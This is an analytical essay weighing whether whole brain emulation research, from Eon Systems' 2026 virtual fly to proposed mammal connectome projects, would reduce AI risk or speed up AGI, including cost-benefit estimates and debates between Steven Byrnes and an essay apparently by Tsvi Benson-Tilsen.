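Some signals between neurons do not pass through synapses. At the 2023 workshop, Barry Bentley presented recordings from *C. elegans* in which only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity had a synapse between them. That figure probably exaggerates the role of non-synaptic signals, since two unconnected neurons can be active together when a third drives both. His molecular evidence is more direct. Most receptors for the worm's neurotransmitters are on cells that have no synapse with the cells releasing them, so the neurotransmitters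 must reach them by other routes. Another speaker, Renaud Jolivet, argued that modellers also neglect glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and that nobody has good models of what glia compute.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, doubts in his 2023 post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that anyone can copy a brain by measuring its low-level parts without understanding what those parts are for. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this understanding might be unnecessary. They could be right, but without a theory of what matters, researchers have to measure many things in case they matter.

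Plasticity is probably the hardest part. According to the memo, the rules for how neurons respond from one millisecond to the next are largely within reach, but there seems to be no good way to measure how they change over hours and days. Scientists would need to look at the same synapses repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue.

One alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different times. The memo roughly estimates that a million measurements would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation would need, because nobody has learned the full rules for even one type of neuron. Simulating the molecules is currently much more expensive. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump that receives a synapse,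 took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many pathways.

### The flies of 2026

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made the most publicised recent attempt to turn a brain map into a working virtual animal. Michael Andregg announced a virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (March 2026). He had spoken about computing requirements at the 2023 workshop.

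Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, describes a more modest achievement. The company connected an existing brain model to an existing virtual body. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections taken from a real fly. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The virtual body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator.

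In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to brush off virtual dust and then eats. Taste and touch activate the matching sensory neurons, the signals spread through the brain model, and a few output neurons make the body turn, walk, groom or feed. The brain model and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds.

Engineers supplied much of what happens between the brain and the legs. They chose by hand how strongly the output neurons affect the body, and the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated visual system has little effect on behaviour. The simulated fly has no plasticity, so it can't form long-term memories. Feeding and grooming had already worked in the earlier brain model, which had no body, and researchers had compared the results with activity in real flies. In its technical account, the company does not explain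 how the 91% was measured, and it warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full behaviour.

Neuroscientists objected that a trained controller could make almost any network look like a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked after training. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said that a randomly wired network might do the same, and that Eon had not published enough to show that its model was better than a random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, agreed that Eon's model was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

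The objection applies most strongly to the walking. The earlier tests of feeding and grooming remain good evidence that a wiring map can predict some circuits. To show that the map explains more, Eon would need to replace it with a scrambled one, as Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested, and see which behaviours disappear.

Eon gives safety from AI as one purpose of its work. Andregg contrasts uploads that keep a person's values and moral intuitions with opaque AI systems built by a few laboratories, and says uploads could run fast enough to keep up with AI. He also wants to treat diseases and discover the brain's algorithms for intelligence. The technical account doesn't mention safety, and the fly demonstration didn't test whether an upload keeps a person's values.

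In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has about 166,700 neurons, more than any other complete brain map, and, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, 125 million synaptic connections. The map came out of a decade-long partnership.

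This is an anatomical map, not a simulation, so it has no behaviour to test and cannot learn. Its main subject is how male and female brains differ. It should still help modellers trace signals to the neurons that move the body. Eon could not do this with its brain map, and many of those neurons are in the nerve cord. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes how hobbyists were running simplified versions of the map in video games within weeks. The Minecraft version uses the same kind of simple neuron as Eon's fly. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as this map.

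### If AGI comes first

The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it gives emulation almost no chance of coming first. Even with help from a superintelligent AI, the memo estimates that an emulation would take months at best, because much of the work involves growing cells, preparing tissue and testing animals.

| Stage | Estimated time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
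| Functional model | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
| Mouse test | 2–4 months | The team must scan a mouse, run the copy and compare its behaviour, then correct any errors |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | The team must prepare, image and reconstruct the whole brain |

Each stage mostly depends on the one before, so together they take between seven and 20 months. The memo's author thinks the work would take about six months at best, with around $10 billion of equipment and almost no failures, and could easily take more than a year. A careful team might also test monkeys before killing a human volunteer for a scan.

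Even the longer schedule leaves little time to test whether a copy stays stable. A mouse test lasting a few months is unlikely to reveal an error in the plasticity rules that changes someone's character over several years. Skipping longer tests would produce an emulation sooner, but nobody would have good reason to trust it.

The memo's guess is that if AGI is five years away, everything the field achieves before then would shorten this schedule by only about one month, because later AI could redo most of it. There is little evidence for that number. The reasoning is plausible for software, but less so for a finished mouse connectome, because any AI would need time to collect the data. Having the connectome already would save that time only if the scan had recorded the right molecules.

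An emulation that arrives a year after AGI could still matter if governments paused further AI development for that whole year. If the pause had a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35% chance of lasting 12 months.

### Can AI speed up the work?

AI is improving much faster than emulation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

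Schons estimates that emulating a fly or a young fish will take at least three years. If the current trend holds, the length of software tasks AI can complete would double ten more times in that period, from 27 hours to about 13 years of full-time work. The trend could slow, and the ability to complete long software tasks is not the same as AGI. But Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human is about two decades away, so AI progress would have to slow enormously for emulation to arrive first on his schedule.

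Supporters can reply that the same AI will speed up neuroscience, as it already has for brain mapping. The 2023 Wellcome report projected that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars, while Schons now thinks one is possible in about five years for $100 million. Much of the difference comes from AI that traces neurons. Better AI could also choose more informative experiments, run molecular simulations with less computing power and learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

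Schons doubts that these gains will extend to the whole project, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Even if AI did all the analysis at no cost, researchers would still have to build thousands of microscopes, wait for neurons to mature and test whether a copied mouse remembers what the original learned. More money could pay for more microscopes, but the neurons would still need time to mature.

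His argument is convincing for the next few years but weaker for the 2040s, when a much better AI might find ways to avoid many of the experiments. But that AI would probably be close to AGI itself, because working out the rules of plasticity and directing thousands of laboratory robots would involve much of the intellectual work that defines AGI. Such progress is therefore more likely to shorten the wait for emulation after AGI than to make emulation arrive first.

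Emulation could arrive before advanced AI if AI became very good at biology and image analysis but stalled elsewhere, or if governments allowed these specialised tools while holding back general ones. METR's figures show no sign of a stall, so emulation would probably arrive first only if there were a deliberate and lasting limit on general AI.

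## Does the research itself reduce or increase the danger?

Work towards an emulation produces brain maps, neuron models and new laboratory tools long before it produces a digital person. Some of these could help make AI safe, and others could help people build AI sooner. If AGI is likely to arrive before an emulation, these by-products may matter more than the emulation.

### The case for mapping brains

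In April 2023, a month before the Oxfordshire workshop, Steven Byrnes argued that better brain mapping would help alignment more than it would help AI developers. In his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion, and they produce the reward signals that guide what the rest of the brain learns.

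Anyone who worked out how the cortex learns might be able to build a powerful AI. To make that AI care about people, they would also need to know how the brain produces social drives. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex as late as possible. He thinks neuroscience is doing the opposite, because almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning areas.

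A wiring map would help researchers understand the drives more than it would help them understand how the cortex learns. The cortex's wiring mostly records what an animal has already learned, much as a trained neural network's weights do, and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Scientists have also studied the cortex heavily and have mapped a cubic millimetre of it in a mouse. The circuits of the hypothalamus differ from one another, so researchers must work out each one separately. Byrnes later estimated that there are a few thousand relevant groups of neurons and that laboratories characterise about ten a year, so the job would take centuries at that rate. A map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not explain what each one does.

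In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Adam Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress to pay for maps of this kind. The National Science Foundation would give a new organisation $30 million a year for five years. Of the $150 million total, about $50 million would buy equipment and $100 million would cover running costs. Payne runs E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, the organisation behind it. Byrnes says he had some part in the proposal.

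The organisation would map the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing them might show which reward circuits these mammals share and which vary with their social lives.

| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes, test the sample preparation and release images of about 10 cubic millimetres of brain |
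| 2 | Complete a male mouse connectome that labels the main neurotransmitters and cell types |
| 3 | Label the reward circuits and release an online viewer |
| 4 | Add three more species and invite alignment researchers to search for circuits that steer behaviour |
| 5 | Finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users |

This schedule is ambitious. It allows about $30 million for each connectome, but Schons thinks the first mouse connectome would cost about $100 million even after five more years of work.

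Marblestone and Payne hope that the mapped circuits will serve as a reference design for an AI's motivations, but they do not explain how a laboratory would turn a vole's bonding circuit into a reward signal for a language model. A vole's attachment to its mate is quite different from concern for strangers, and Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees. The organisation would also map the cortex and publish everything, so if Byrnes is wrong that the cortex's wiring reveals little, AI developers would benefit too.

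### The danger of getting halfway

An online essay, apparently by the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, makes the most detailed case that emulation research is harmful by default. The author accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks, but thinks that solving only 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad. The author also thinks that a project which makes real progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

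The argument begins with the premise that scientists usually get expensive, noisy partial results first and then improve on them. Parts of the brain differ in size, depth, speed and complexity, so new tools will make some of them accessible long before others. A project could conceivably collect no data until its scanner was nearly complete and then get everything at once, but that would be unusual.

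Researchers will therefore be able to make partial brain emulations well before they can emulate a person. A partial brain emulation reproduces some aspect of what makes brains intelligent, but it need not speak or think. On the essay's account, a model that accurately predicts a single neuron's behavior over a long period would qualify.

AI developers could then take over the neuroscientists' work. They are better than neuroscientists at turning an idea into a working system, and they do not need a whole brain. A company could take a good emulation of a mouse's cortex, enlarge it many times over, and train it with ordinary machine learning. The author points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist has described the goal as finding the brain's core algorithm. Astera Neuro has a similar plan. Both would have strong reasons to use better tools for studying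 the brain.

Emulation research might also make the emulation less human. When researchers cannot measure part of the brain, they can train a substitute until the whole system performs well. But it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to be human, and many mechanisms that no person has could be useful. The result might behave like a particular person for 30 seconds, then drift away as its artificial learning rules took effect. It would be more capable than before but less worthy of trust.

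Some supporters hope to avoid this by copying only the brain's fast electrical signals, without discovering its learning rules. The author replies that such a copy could not form new concepts or lasting memories, so it would be about as useful as a language model. A commenter on the essay proposed dividing work among many copies that each stay faithful for only a limited time. The author was sceptical that half an hour would be enough, but thought five to ten hours might make a difference and a month probably would. These are guesses, but if a ten-hour copy could do important work, a project could do some good before solving 95% of the problems.

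Another possible remedy is for one large project to keep its results secret until the emulation is ready. The author considers this implausible because the work would take many years, and staff would leave and take their knowledge with them. Outsiders would also find a method easier to reproduce even if all they knew was that it worked. Copying the brain without trying to understand it would not solve the problem, because the tools would be able to copy a small piece of cortex before they could copy a whole brain.

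The author would consider a crash programme under some conditions. If Flourish or another group had already discovered the dangerous algorithms but had not yet built a dangerous AI with them, emulation research would have few secrets left to reveal, and a race to finish a human emulation might be worthwhile. The case would also be stronger if AI developers had trouble using partial emulations, or if a copy that could not learn turned out to be both easy to make and useful.

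### Would AI developers want the pieces?

One commenter thought leaks would hardly matter. The commenter argued that AI companies are progressing fast enough to build AGI without the leaked research unless governments ban AGI research, and that under a ban the companies could not use what leaked. The essay's author replied that a ban would be hardest to enforce against new ideas that need little computing power, and that emulation research might produce such ideas.

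The author also pointed out that the usual plan for emulations assumes that a human brain can do something important that AI systems cannot. If so, researchers would have to get that ability into software before they could finish the emulation, and AI developers could copy it. If not, it is unclear what the emulation is for. This argument is strong against plans that rely on an emulation's intelligence, but weaker against plans that use a copied person as a trusted overseer, whose values matter more than their ability. But an overseer also needs to learn and judge new situations well, so even that plan requires much of what an AI developer would want.

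The essay is less convincing about how easily companies could use the pieces. The commenter who thought leaks would hardly matter also observed that developers can inspect every number inside a language model without understanding how it works, so a copied brain might be just as obscure. Byrnes, who doubts that anyone can copy a brain without understanding it, notes that the fastest computers cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time. A detailed copy of some cortex would likewise be slow and expensive, and a company would probably need to find the simpler algorithm inside it to make it competitive. The essay's author thinks that a company could train the copy instead. That might work, but nobody has shown that a trained piece of copied cortex would outperform an ordinary neural network of the same cost.

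### What Byrnes and the essay's author disagree about

Byrnes agrees with the essay's main claim. If someone announced a plan to emulate human brains without giving details, he would tentatively guess that the work was harmful. The essay leans slightly toward the view that brain mapping alone could be beneficial. Byrnes and the essay differ on whether a large mapping project is worth the risk.

Byrnes suggested that he and the author had different strategies. Someone who wants to delay AGI for as long as possible should oppose anything that might speed it up, while someone trying to solve alignment should accept a small loss of time for a large gain in knowledge. The author thought this might be right but was unsure it settled the matter, and would still hesitate even if alignment were solvable and a big mapping project noticeably improved the odds. People have often defended risky AI research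 by promising safety benefits, and in the author's view the results were bad and funders could not tell which promises to believe. Byrnes replied that this record justifies suspicion, but that one still has to examine each argument.

They also make different predictions. Byrnes expects that mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem will yield important lessons about alignment. The author doubts it, because research that avoids studying how intelligence works is unlikely to explain what values are. The author believes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI considerably. Byrnes thinks nobody can stop basic research everywhere, so people will have to solve alignment sooner or later. He also considers early mapping useful even if AGI is decades away, because a basic human connectome might not be ready until 2040 or 2050 and would then take years to study.

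They seem to disagree more about these predictions than about their goals, since both want more time as well as a solution. Someone who cared only about delay would have little reason to oppose a map that revealed nothing about how brains learn. The author is unsure whether a connectome would help AI developers at all, and accepts that the existing map of mouse cortex is some evidence for Byrnes's view. Mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem would avoid much of the dispute, but would not be enough for anyone who wanted to build an emulation.

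### The estimate of one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how much emulation research would speed up AI. The memo's author says that Anthropic's AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendix containing the calculation. The calculation assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million is 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives a speedup of 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. More and less cautious assumptions give a range of 0.2 to four days.

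The 3% comes partly from a review of the main inventions in deep learning. On a generous count, neuroscience deserves 20% of the credit over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. The 7% is less reliable because the spending figures are inconsistent. The appendix gives the relevant spending as $1–2 billion a year in one place and $2–4 billion in another, while the main text gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The lowest figure would imply a speed-up of about two days.

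An average of this kind does not address the worry about a partly finished project. The essay already accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience, and attributes this to brain emulation not having progressed far enough to offer much. A project that could emulate working pieces of human cortex would be unlike anything in the historical record.

The appendix does allow for a sudden breakthrough, assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience provides a missing insight and brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10% instead of 3%. But the appendix still assumes that emulation research contributes only in proportion to its spending. A project designed to reproduce human intelligence might be much more likely than ordinary neuroscience to find the insight. If $100 million bought a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by a year, the expected speed-up would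 be nearly four days. With a 10% chance, it would be about five weeks.

Nobody has a good way to estimate that chance. It is probably small for $100 million, which Schons optimistically estimates would pay for emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. One day is therefore a reasonable guess for a modest grant, but not for a crash programme large enough to bring human emulation close.

### What $100 million would buy

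The memo also estimates how much good the money would do. Its author expects emulations to be irrelevant if AI development continues freely after AGI, so the money has value only if governments halt that development. Even then, getting emulations earlier helps only if the halt would have collapsed between the new arrival date and the old one.

Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and the money brings it forward by d months. The chance that the halt lasts about T months is e^(−hT), and the chance that it collapses within a given period of d months is roughly hd. The chance that the money matters is therefore about:

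hd × e^(−hT)

The chance is small if h is very low, because the halt would have lasted long enough anyway, and also if h is very high, because the halt collapses before either date. It is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals d/(eT), and e is about 2.718. For d = 0.3 and T = 12, that gives 0.3 ÷ 32.6, or 0.9%. The memo's author lowers this to 0.3% because a real halt is unlikely to collapse at exactly this rate.

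The rest of the calculation is a multiplication:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months | A guess at what the whole field could save, multiplied by the money's share of its spending |
| Chance that the time saved matters | 0.3% | The formula, then lowered by judgement |
| Chance that emulations are useful in principle | 10% | Guess |
| Chance that a halt is politically possible, if they are | 10% | Guess |
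| Cut in risk if emulations arrive in time | 1,000 basis points | Guess, which the author calls generous |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 1,000 of them are ten percentage points. The last four inputs multiply to 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. The first $10 million would achieve 1.5 basis points per billion, and the author thinks a grant of that size might be worth making. Returns diminish quickly, so spending $1 billion would achieve only 0.05 basis points per billion.

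The result depends only weakly on how long a halt would last. A halt averaging five years would give about 0.4%, and one averaging three months would give about 0.2%. The guesses matter much more. Someone who thought that emulations being useful and a halt being possible each had a 50% chance would get a result 25 times higher. If the money saved two months instead of 0.3, perhaps by paying for a mouse connectome with the right molecular labels, the result would be nearly seven times higher.

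The memo dismisses a day of faster AI progress as negligible but doesn't subtract the resulting harm from the benefit, which is also tiny. By its figures, $100 million lowers the risk by 0.03 basis points and brings AGI forward by 0.8 days. The harm would exceed the benefit if an extra year of preparation lowered the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who values time for alignment research as much as Byrnes does would probably expect a year to lower it by much more than that. The one-day estimate therefore doesn't show that the research is safe to fund.

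### The halt that emulation would need

The calculation assumes that emulation takes 12 months after AGI, so a halt would need to last about that long. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is at most a quarter of the time needed, and less than half of the seven months that the memo's stages take at their fastest. Several waits in a row would not add up to a halt, because AI would improve between them. Amodei also opposes a general pause, so even a government that adopted his whole plan would not create the conditions under which emulation research would be beneficial.

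A government that imposed a year-long halt would have to let existing AI systems work on neuroscience while stopping anyone from building better ones. Partial emulations would be especially dangerous during the halt because, with ordinary AGI research banned, emulation would be one of the few legal ways to study how intelligence works. A discovery about how the cortex learns could help someone break the ban with relatively little computing power. Governments could restrict access to the results, but the essay's author thinks that kind of secrecy would fail.
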